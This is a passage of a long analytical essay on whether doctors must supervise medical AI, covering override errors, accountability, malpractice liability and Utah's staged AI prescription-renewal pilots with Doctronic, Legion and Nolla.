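This is a good reason not to treat a higher diagnostic score as proof of better care. The Kenyan trial is a poor example to use against Emanuel, though, because clinicians stayed in charge and ignored much of the AI's advice. He could cite it as another case of people wasting an AI's help. Ranji's standard also applies to supervision, and no trial described so far has shown that patients are healthier when a doctor reviews an AI's consultations than when nobody does.

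The JAMA article cites one trial that comes closer to measuring patients' health. In 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. Reaching the right dose sooner is an advantage in itself, although it isn't the same as having fewer heart attacks or amputations. Adjusting insulin is also unusually suited to a machine, since it consists of small changes in response to regular measurements.

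The cardiologist Eric Topol objected more simply that none of the studies were of real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". This is true of most of the evidence, but too sweeping if he meant to include the insulin trial and the K Health visits. Emanuel largely concedes the point. He told Southwick that AI needs testing in real clinics, but that the lack of arrangements for approval, liability and payment prevents it. On his account, doctors have to supervise AI because nobody has tested it alone, and that requirement also prevents the testing.

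Researchers can partly escape this circle without putting patients at risk, as those in Córdoba did by keeping ordinary double reading alongside the AI strategy. A clinic could do something similar with consultations by storing the AI's original plan and letting the doctor change it. Other doctors would then compare the two versions of each changed plan without knowing which was which. This would show whether the changes helped more often than they hurt, and how serious the differences were. It wouldn't show how patients would have fared under the AI's original plans; finding that out would eventually take a randomised trial.

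### The original argument turned round

The argument against replacement starts from the premise that a qualified clinician must supervise medical AI. People who give safety as the reason usually point to the AI's errors. The formula shows that this isn't enough, because a doctor can leave many of those errors uncorrected while making new ones. A safety case for supervision has to show that it prevents more harm than it causes for the particular system and task.

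Many studies couldn't detect harm from supervision if it existed. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends testing whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, and considers direct contests between AI and physicians misleading, partly because regulations require human oversight. In the hotel review experiment, this comparison would have shown a gain of 14 percentage points from giving people the AI, but missed that the AI did four points better without them. The recommended test is right for a hospital that has already decided to keep its doctors in charge, but it can't justify that decision.

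The comparison with doctors alone still matters to patients. If a clinic can choose only between an unaided doctor and a supervised AI, the experiments favour the supervised AI, even where the supervisor makes it somewhat worse. In Vaccaro's data, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. Those who think one doctor supervising many consultations is already a large gain can therefore accept much of Emanuel's argument. They would only have to admit that removing the doctor could increase the gain, in accuracy as well as in time.

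The argument also does not show that nobody should check the AI. A clinician who reads a sample of cases to find faults in the system, but cannot change those decisions, has a wrongful override rate of zero. Under escalation, the AI chooses which cases to hand over, ideally those in which the doctor is more likely to be right. The case against supervision is strongest when a doctor must approve every decision in advance and is free to change anything, which is close to the arrangement the AMA prefers.

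## Reasons for a human doctor that do not rest on accuracy

Some defenders of supervision would keep a doctor in charge even if the AI made better decisions alone. They think somebody must answer for each decision, that doctors do much more than make decisions, or that patients want a human doctor. Others point to the law, which still mostly holds the doctor responsible.

More accurate AI wouldn't by itself defeat any of these reasons, but acting on them would mean accepting more avoidable errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases when it works alone and in 3% when a doctor can change its decisions. Keeping the doctor would then lead to 100 extra wrong decisions in every 10,000 cases. That might be acceptable if most of the errors were trivial, but hardly if they were missed heart attacks.

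### Who owns the risk

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard made the case for accountability in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026. Rodman also co-wrote the study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed emergency physicians. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the two accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and medical records. But they think deciding what to do next is a different kind of problem, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept.

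Suppose an 82-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat. Guidelines recommend a blood thinner, which would lower her risk of a stroke. But she falls often, lives alone and fears bleeding more than a stroke, so going without the drug may be right for her. Parsons and Rodman point out that guidelines reflect the people researchers happened to study, and that real patients often have other illnesses or goals. They write that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, "and someone must answer for ..."

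In their view, a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome." They also expect ownership to change what the clinician decides. A clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and one who expects to see the patient again considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

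These last two claims are about the quality of decisions, so they do rest on accuracy in a broad sense. Researchers could test them, for instance by asking patients a year later whether they regretted the treatment. Accountability could also make decisions worse, since doctors who fear a lawsuit sometimes order tests that protect themselves more than the patient, a habit known as defensive medicine. Emergency doctors seldom see the same patient twice, yet few people would call them unaccountable.

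Perhaps a patient is owed a person who took the decision seriously and will explain it afterwards, even if that person decides no better than a machine would. No experiment could refute this part of the argument, but it still has to be weighed against the extra wrong decisions.

The condition that the clinician still reasons about the decision is hard to meet under most forms of supervision. In the worked example, the doctor who approved every plan had about a hundred to review each day, with three minutes for each. A doctor working at that speed signs plans without reasoning much about them. Even a doctor who takes longer may partly adopt the machine's reasoning, as the trained physicians in Pakistan seem to have done in the trial that Bihorac describes.

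It is harder still when the AI gives no reasons. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, describes looking at a spot that software has flagged and wondering whether it is really abnormal or whether the software has detected something he is missing. A radiologist in that position can veto the finding, but can't say much to defend either accepting or rejecting it.

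So if Parsons and Rodman are right about what ownership requires, a doctor who rapidly approves AI decisions doesn't provide it. The 82-year-old needs a doctor who talks with her about strokes and bleeding. Their argument is much weaker for renewing a blood-pressure prescription that has suited a patient for six years, since there are hardly any risks to weigh.

### Whether a company could answer instead

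An injured patient may want whoever is responsible to explain what happened, provide money to live on, face some penalty for carelessness, and give an assurance that it won't happen to anyone else. A doctor is not obviously the best party to do all of this. A company with adequate insurance can pay at least as much as a doctor can, and it can correct a fault in every clinic at once.

Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist, objects that AI can't yet bear responsibility. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, he argues that AI can replace physicians only once it can exercise judgement under uncertainty and bear the consequences, and that removing them before then shifts the risk onto patients. Seth is chief medical innovation officer at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and so has a reason to want them kept. His worry is still sound wherever nobody has arranged for someone else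 to pay when patients are harmed. But software doesn't have to bear responsibility itself if its maker does, as with a faulty pacemaker.

Some companies have started to take on this liability. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, took this as a possible sign that technology companies are beginning to accept shared liability. An insurer that pays for an AI's mistakes also has a reason to count them, and can charge more for a system that harms more people. But insurers have so far been reluctant to cover fully autonomous radiology software, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

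A company's responsibility would differ from a doctor's in at least two ways. The company bears the total cost of claims, so it might pay for a few injuries a year rather than fix an expensive fault. It also has no relationship with the patient. Nobody at the company decided that this particular woman should go without a blood thinner, so her family can't get an explanation from the person who made the decision.

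Suing a company may also be harder than suing a doctor. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, lists some of the difficulties in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Several parties may have built the system, the fault may lie inside a model that nobody can interpret, and the harm may appear only after the system is in use. He still thinks courts around the US are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

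Adding a supervising doctor doesn't necessarily make it clearer who is liable. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. The company couldn't have used that defence if the AI had been autonomous, so the patient's family might have had an easier claim. A law that let AI work alone would have to ensure this by naming who pays and requiring enough insurance to cover the claim.

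### The hotel doorman

Rory Sutherland, a British advertising executive, tells a story about a hotel that defines its doorman's job as opening the door. The hotel replaces him with an automatic door and saves his salary, but then finds that he also hailed taxis, recognised regular guests, kept troublemakers out and made the place look expensive.

Bob Wachter applied the comparison to doctors in a newsletter post in August 2026. Someone who thinks a doctor's job is to diagnose patients and choose their treatment will think an AI that does both has replaced the doctor, and may notice the rest of the job only once it is gone. In his introduction to Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply, Wachter complains that they give "short shrift" to everything else physicians bring to their meetings with patients.

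Radiology fits the comparison fairly well. Works in Progress reports that radiologists spend less than half of their time on diagnosis, and gives this as one of three reasons why AI hasn't replaced them. Medical students don't seem to have expected AI to replace radiologists. The number of American medical students going into diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*.

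Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that a hotel that keeps a doorman out of habit wastes some money, but nobody dies. If a hospital let doctors overrule a more accurate AI for the sake of the other things doctors do, patients' health would suffer.

If the AI really is better at diagnosis, the reply works against giving doctors the final say on it, but not against employing them for the rest of the job. A hotel can install an automatic door and keep the doorman, who then has more time for the guests. A clinic could let AI choose the drug and have a doctor explain it, notice that the patient seems depressed, and find out why they stopped taking the last one. Patients could also die if nobody does that work, since a correctly chosen drug doesn't help a patient who never takes it.

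The comparison to a doorman is also a poor defence of supervision as most people propose it. A doctor who reads a hundred transcripts a day never meets the patients, and so does almost none of the work that Wachter wants to protect.

People other than doctors could also do the rest of the job. Akido already sends a medical assistant or community health worker to meet the patient while software works out the diagnosis. A nurse may well be better than a doctor at persuading someone to take their pills. For the woman who wants her usual prescription renewed, there may be very little else to do.

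### What patients say and what they do

Most patients say they want a doctor in charge. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. More than half viewed AI in healthcare positively, but about 73% preferred decisions led by a physician, even if they were slightly less accurate.

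This is close to the question at issue, because respondents had to decide whether to give up some accuracy for a human doctor. But "slightly" is vague, and they might have answered differently if the question had mentioned one extra missed cancer in every thousand patients. The researchers collected the answers in 2023, when few people had talked to a chatbot about their health. Everyone they asked was already at a hospital, so the survey left out people who can't get to a doctor.

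In practice, however, many people already take health questions to AI. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, by Vinod Khosla and a co-author, opens by observing that Americans have asked ChatGPT about suspicious spots for as long as it has existed. Khosla and his co-author then reject the medical societies' position that doctors must always have the final say.

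People can use a chatbot without choosing it over a doctor, since it is available at midnight, costs little or nothing, and doesn't stop them from making an appointment in the morning. Many users may be deciding whether to see a doctor at all, or checking what one has told them. OpenAI's figure also covers questions about diet and exercise, which few people would have taken to a doctor. The figure shows that people will consult unsupervised AI about their health, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would let AI treat them.

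A better test would offer patients a real choice. McCormick's patients could choose between an AI consultation today and the usual three-to-four-month wait for a doctor. A clinic could record what each patient chose, for which complaint, and whether they chose the same way the next time. Some people who say in surveys that they want a doctor would probably choose the AI for a rash but not for chest pain.

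If 73% of patients want a physician to lead, that is a good reason to offer them one, but a weak reason to forbid the other 27% from choosing an AI that is at least as safe. It is also unclear whether the 73% would be satisfied with a doctor they never meet who approves the AI's plan in a minute and a half, since they presumably want someone who will listen to them.

Wachter expects patients to keep valuing what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and treatment, and he may be right. But that preference will be easier to act on for people who can pay for a doctor's time. If insurers start charging extra for a human doctor, a fall in visits to doctors would partly reflect what patients can afford.

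### When a doctor follows or overrules the AI

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. It depends on what doctors do, so an AI's recommendation doesn't count as the standard merely because the AI is accurate.

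AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a legal analysis of eight situations in which a doctor follows or rejects an AI's advice. There was essentially no case law on medical AI at the time, but the analysis concluded that doctors would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care. In four combinations of advice and response, the doctor's decision is wrong for the patient. If the patient is injured, the rule gives these results:

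| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Standard care, which is right for this patient | Overrules it | Yes |
| Unusual care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |
| Unusual care, which is right for this patient | Overrules it | No |

The doctor is safe in both cases where the patient received standard care and liable in both cases where the patient didn't, whether or not the AI was right. A cautious doctor will therefore accept the AI's advice when it agrees with ordinary practice and reject it otherwise. Used this way, the AI can still prevent lapses, such as a forgotten blood test, but it can't improve on what doctors usually do.

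This affects the dispute over whether doctors worsen the results of a more accurate AI. If the AI is more accurate partly because it recommends things doctors wouldn't have thought of, a doctor takes a legal risk by following those recommendations but not by overruling them. Doctors would then make some mistaken overrides out of sensible self-protection, and training them to trust the AI wouldn't prevent these.

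But the standard of care may change to include the use of AI, as Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes. The AMA's *Issue brief AI state advocacy policy priorities* also raises the question of what liability doctors might face for not using AI, as well as for using it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who oversee automated systems can take the blame when those systems fail, even though they had little control over them. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had seldom practised. Much of the public discussion afterwards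 was about their mistakes.

A supervising doctor can easily end up in the same position. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a doctor who reviews 100 of its decisions a day, 220 days a year, will face 220 errors a year. If the doctor catches one in three, which was the average when researchers planted faulty messages, about 150 will go out uncorrected under that doctor's name. Most will do no harm, but the doctor will have formally approved them all. Michelle Mello's question about fairness applies to this doctor, who would be "holding the bag", as she put it in Health Populi.

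Whether it is fair to blame the doctor for a missed error depends on what the doctor could have done. Blame seems reasonable if the kidney result was on the screen and the doctor clicked past it, but not if the AI never received the result, because the doctor then had no realistic chance to notice. The difficult cases are in between, where any one error was easy to see but nobody could have stayed alert enough to catch them all. Blaming the doctor for those errors punishes them for a limit everyone has, and does nothing to change the daily target that made the mistake likely.

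The Alabama case suggests that companies may find a human in the loop convenient whether or not the human catches any errors. A developer whose contract leaves the final decision to a doctor also shifts much of the risk to the doctor. With that protection, the company has less reason to improve its software or to ask that doctors get enough time to check it.

### The AMA's proposal

In October 2026 the AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to who had the authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much is outside their control. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays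 out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's legal costs.

The missed kidney problem shows how such a division might work. If the hospital's records system never passed the result to the AI, the hospital was in the best position to prevent the harm. If the AI received the result but failed to account for it, the developer was, and if the doctor dismissed a warning from the AI, the doctor was. A real case could easily involve all three, and a court would have to decide how much each contributed.

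In November the AMA went further and asked for new laws. Bettelheim reports that it wants doctors protected when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible if it caused harm. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation that a doctor may have no way of checking and that is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis.

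This is a lobby's request for protection for its own members, but it rests on a reasonable principle, that the party that can most easily prevent an injury should have the strongest reason to do so. At present that party often doesn't. Curtis, a lawyer at the AMA, says in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* that the prevailing view is that doctors are "ultimately responsible" once they engage with AI. Anderson told Tanner that healthcare providers are still the liable party in most US states, and described a standoff between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them.

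Hospitals can settle some questions of liability by contract. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to take advantage of a buyer's market by bargaining for indemnification by the developer, proof against the disclaimers in its terms of use, and a requirement that it carry enough insurance. A large hospital may get these terms, but a family doctor with one partner probably won't. Courts will settle the rest over time. An expert quoted in Medical Brief expects inconsistent results at first and thinks the uncertainty raises costs for everyone who develops or adopts AI.

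The AMA's two positions are hard to combine. It wants doctors to keep the final say over medical decisions, and under its own test, more authority should bring more responsibility. The positions are compatible if doctors stay liable only for errors they could have seen. But broad protection from liability for anyone who uses a product "as intended" would cover many doctors who approved a bad plan too quickly. It would also remove the stake in the outcome that Parsons and Rodman consider essential. A doctor who faces no consequences for the AI's mistakes is not accountable for them in any useful sense, which removes an important reason for having a doctor supervise the AI.

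### How malpractice law could push doctors out

For now, the law helps keep doctors involved. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued that malpractice law could eventually push doctors out.

They argue that once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis and widely available, an injured patient can claim that a competent doctor would have used it, and courts will come to treat its use as the standard of care. At first, a doctor and a machine may do better together than either would alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor adds less, and hospitals come under growing legal and ethical pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine.

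The table above shows why the pressure would be so strong. If standard care comes to mean whatever the AI recommends, the two rows with unusual recommendations disappear. A doctor who follows the AI is then always safe from liability, while one who overrules it is liable whenever the AI turns out to have been right. Most doctors would overrule it only when they were very sure. The hospital would be paying for supervisors who almost always agree with the AI, which would give it a financial reason to cut them.

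Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warned that if machines make nearly all diagnoses, new medical records will consist mostly of machines' conclusions, and later systems will learn from those. Doctors may no longer be able to audit or understand the results, and care could get worse without anyone being able to say why. The three authors proposed changing liability rules to keep doctors meaningfully involved, even where existing law would favour the machine alone.

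Their worry about losing independent checks is serious, but addressing it doesn't require a doctor in every case. Doctors could diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's answer, which would supply fresh human judgements and keep the doctors in practice. Following patients up to find out what they really had would be an even better check, because the AI and the doctor can both be wrong.

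Seven years later, the first steps of the forecast have only just begun. AI does better than doctors in a growing number of tests, but providers still carry the liability, and there is little sign of courts faulting doctors for not using AI. If the forecast is right, liability isn't really separate from accuracy, because the law favours doctors while they are the standard and would count against them some years after machines became clearly better.

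### A supervisor, a doctor or somebody to sue

If an AI wrongly renews a blood-pressure prescription, the patient needs somebody to explain what happened, pay for the harm and fix the fault. An insured company could do that, provided the law stops it from blaming a doctor who barely checked the renewal. The company should probably also have to employ people patients can contact, since few patients would be satisfied with an explanation from the software that made the mistake.

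The 82-year-old deciding about a blood thinner also needs time with someone who understands both the risks and her, and who will still be willing to discuss the decision if it goes badly. Parsons and Rodman's argument and Wachter's both apply fully to her. The survey evidence does too, if she is one of the many patients who would give up a little accuracy to have a human doctor.

Patients don't arrive sorted into these two kinds. A routine renewal becomes a real decision when the patient mentions that the pills make her dizzy and that she would rather stop taking them and accept the risk. The AI has to detect this and pass the case to a doctor. If it often fails to, that is a reason to have a person review every renewal, but it is again a reason based on accuracy.

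These reasons favour giving more of doctors' time to talking with patients, and less to reviewing cases, than most supervision schemes do. In the worked example, a doctor reviewed every case for 3 minutes and saw one patient in ten for 15 minutes, an average of 4.5 minutes per case. In the same time, the doctor could skip the reviews and see three patients in ten for 15 minutes each. The clinic would treat just as many people, and three times as many of them would meet a doctor. The other seven in ten would have only the company to hold to account, so this would be acceptable only if the AI were safe enough without review and good at choosing which patients should see the doctor.

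## How supervision is being withdrawn in stages

Some regulators now want to reduce supervision of medical AI in stages, much as it is reduced for trainee surgeons. A trainee operates with a senior surgeon in the room, later with one somewhere in the building, and eventually alone, with each step depending on performance at the one before. For AI, the stages would be prior approval, then after-the-fact review, then checks on a sample. Under such a scheme, the requirement for a clinician to supervise could be lifted if the evidence supported it, whereas those who argue against replacement treat it as fixed.

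The clearest example is Utah, whose legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company and one product while it collects evidence, provided the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months and the office can extend it twice. After that the ordinary rules apply in full, so even a successful pilot can continue beyond three years only if the law changes.

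### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The first medical pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs that the company's AI may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. They range from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

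Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the AI refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI produced the renewal.

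The agreement set out three stages. Doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, review every decision after the fact for the next 1,000, and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made the first stage harder to pass. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move on, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement because the original 250 patients, spread evenly over 192 drugs, would have given reviewers only one or two cases of each. The office also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital for headaches and flecainide for irregular heartbeats.

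Companies in these pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims, and they can't broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's name and licence. In the last stage, that physician will not have read most of the renewals, which comes close to the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

### Doctronic's first results

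In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

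The 97% overstates the AI's performance because only the disagreements went to a second physician, who would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. The 91% is a fairer figure, although it may understate the AI's performance. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, the office reported that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, much of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the independent evaluation that the state has started is important.

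The escalation rate limits how much time the AI can save. If an escalated renewal takes a doctor as long as an ordinary one, a doctor who handled only escalated cases could cover at most 3.6 times as many patients as without the AI. The physicians thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. Without those, the limit would rise to about 5.2 times. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the state office, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

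The evidence on harm is thin but mildly reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious safety incident. Some harm could still go unreported, since a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may not know for months. The office rated the disagreements between the AI and its reviewers as "minor-to-moderate risk" or below. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

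### What doctors object to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from news reports, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board members' call.

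The state refused. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the worry about the first stage, but the board was mostly worried about the later ones. The board only advises the state, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

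Doctronic's proposal contains a reply to the board, which is that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both could be right, since the board describes what doctors ought to do and the company describes what many of them do. A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones, including those that tired doctors sign at the end of the day. If doctors miss kidney problems in ordinary renewals more often than the AI does, requiring a doctor's signature doesn't make patients safer. Doctronic's published results instead compare the AI with its reviewers, who knew they were in a pilot and were probably more careful than usual.

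In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) raised the more technical objection that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone, because both may overlook the same thing. The college wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems and whether it treats some groups of patients worse. It opposed moving to autonomous renewals "unless and until" such evidence exists. Even that evidence might never be enough to end supervision, because the college also wants "appropriate physician oversight" to accompany any such use.

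If a patient wrongly remembers a kidney test as normal, a reviewer who reads only the transcript will be misled along with the AI. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing medical records, and the state's slides for the board list better record requirements among the improvements to the pilot. Requiring access to those records would probably improve safety more than adding a second reviewer who sees the same transcript.

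### Legion, Nolla and August

Legion's pilot covers psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or any controlled substance. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, Legion's sets numerical targets. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, both well above Doctronic's 91%.

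Nolla Health's pilot, approved in autumn 2026, goes further by letting the AI start new treatment. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes how an adult with mild or moderate acne scans their face with an app, which rates the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. The AI can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases.

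| Pilot | What the AI may do | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion | Renew psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | Prescribe acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

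Accounts of Nolla's stages differ in detail. TechSpot and the state's FAQ both describe the last stage as a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. The FAQ adds that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The state also requires at least 95% agreement and no failure to stop when the rules require it. After a severe adverse event, every prescription would again need prior approval.

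August AI, another company, will renew routine prescriptions under the same general rules as Doctronic and Legion. Its pilot had not begun by 8 October 2026.

Nolla's short first stage is easier to defend than it looks. Its chief executive says the eight drugs' side effects are limited to irritated or dry skin, whereas a wrong renewal of a blood thinner can kill someone. The remaining danger is that the AI mistakes another condition for acne and the patient waits weeks before seeing a doctor about it.

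### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose reviewers find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n separate cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

95% upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3/n

With any higher error rate, a run of n clean cases would happen less than 5% of the time.

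| Cases with no serious error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The same rule applies when companies cite evidence from before a pilot. Doctronic's proposal mentions a study of 500 online urgent care visits in which its AI made nothing up. Given that result, the AI could still make things up in as many as 0.6% of visits.

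A limit of 0.6% may be adequate for acne creams, but it clearly isn't for a drug where a mistake can kill. If an AI caused a fatal error in one renewal in 10,000, there would be no deaths in a pilot of 500 patients 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 30,000 renewals without a fatal error. Even an AI that caused one fatal error in 50,000 renewals would have only a 55% chance of achieving that.

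The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. In the experiment with planted errors in messages to patients, doctors caught about a third. If Nolla's reviewers did no better, the limit would be 9/n, so the serious error rate could still be as high as 9% after reviewers found no serious errors in 100 cases, or 1.8% after 500. Showing that serious errors are rarer than one in 10,000 would take 90,000 such cases.

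Agreement rates have the same weakness. An AI that is wrong in 2.7% of cases, supervised by doctors who catch a third of its errors and never overrule it wrongly, would have an agreement rate of 99.1%, which would meet Legion's target for the second stage. Careless reviewers make an AI look ready sooner, and the companies that employ them benefit from an early end to prior approval. The state could guard against this cheaply by requiring companies to plant errors for reviewers to catch.

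Later sampling won't make up for a short first stage, because it misses most rare errors, as it does in mammography. If an AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets one seriously wrong, a reviewer who reads a tenth of them and catches a third of the errors in that sample will notice one about every two and a half years, which is most of the maximum length of a Utah pilot. Patients, pharmacists and hospitals would have to find and report such errors instead.

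Testing for rare harms is still practical. Reviewing 30,000 renewals at 3 minutes each would take 1,500 hours, or most of a year's work for one doctor. That is too much for one clinic, but the AI is the same in every clinic that uses it, so one thorough test could serve them all. Prior approval in each clinic would eventually take far more of doctors' time, and nobody would be combining the results.

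### When the software changes

A human doctor is much the same a month after passing an exam, but an AI may have changed. If Doctronic tunes its system to escalate less, renewals that it used to hand to a doctor will go straight to the pharmacy, and its earlier record provides the least evidence about those cases. Strictly, the count should start again after such a change.

Restarting from zero after every update would be excessive, since correcting a spelling mistake doesn't make the AI more dangerous. It would also discourage companies from fixing faults. A company could instead run the new version on stored cases, as the Swedish mammography researchers plan to do, and have doctors review only the cases where the decision changed. If 300 of 30,000 decisions changed, reviewing them at 3 minutes each would take 15 hours. This works less well for conversations, because the new version might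 have asked the patient different questions, and nobody knows how the patient would have answered.

The FDA lets a device maker seek authorisation for a plan that lists future changes and how the company will test each one. Once the plan is authorised, the company can make those changes without a new application. Utah's pilots have no exact equivalent, though the state must approve changes to a company's proposal in writing. In a commentary described by TechTarget, the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially alters a product after the state has accepted it and the new version gets less scrutiny than the first. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs that it left off its original list for safety reasons. Each new drug would need its own evidence, and the change to 250 prescriptions per group suggests that Utah has accepted this.

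### Proposals for ending case-by-case review

Utah's pilots are temporary, and the state's slides list four possible replacements: AI working with a physician, a licence modelled on a doctor's, structured clinical trials, and monitoring of the system throughout its life. Under the licence, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, then the state would monitor a "digital residency", and continuing enforcement would follow. The office also had about 40 further pilot proposals to assess, which is a lot when each agreement is negotiated separately.

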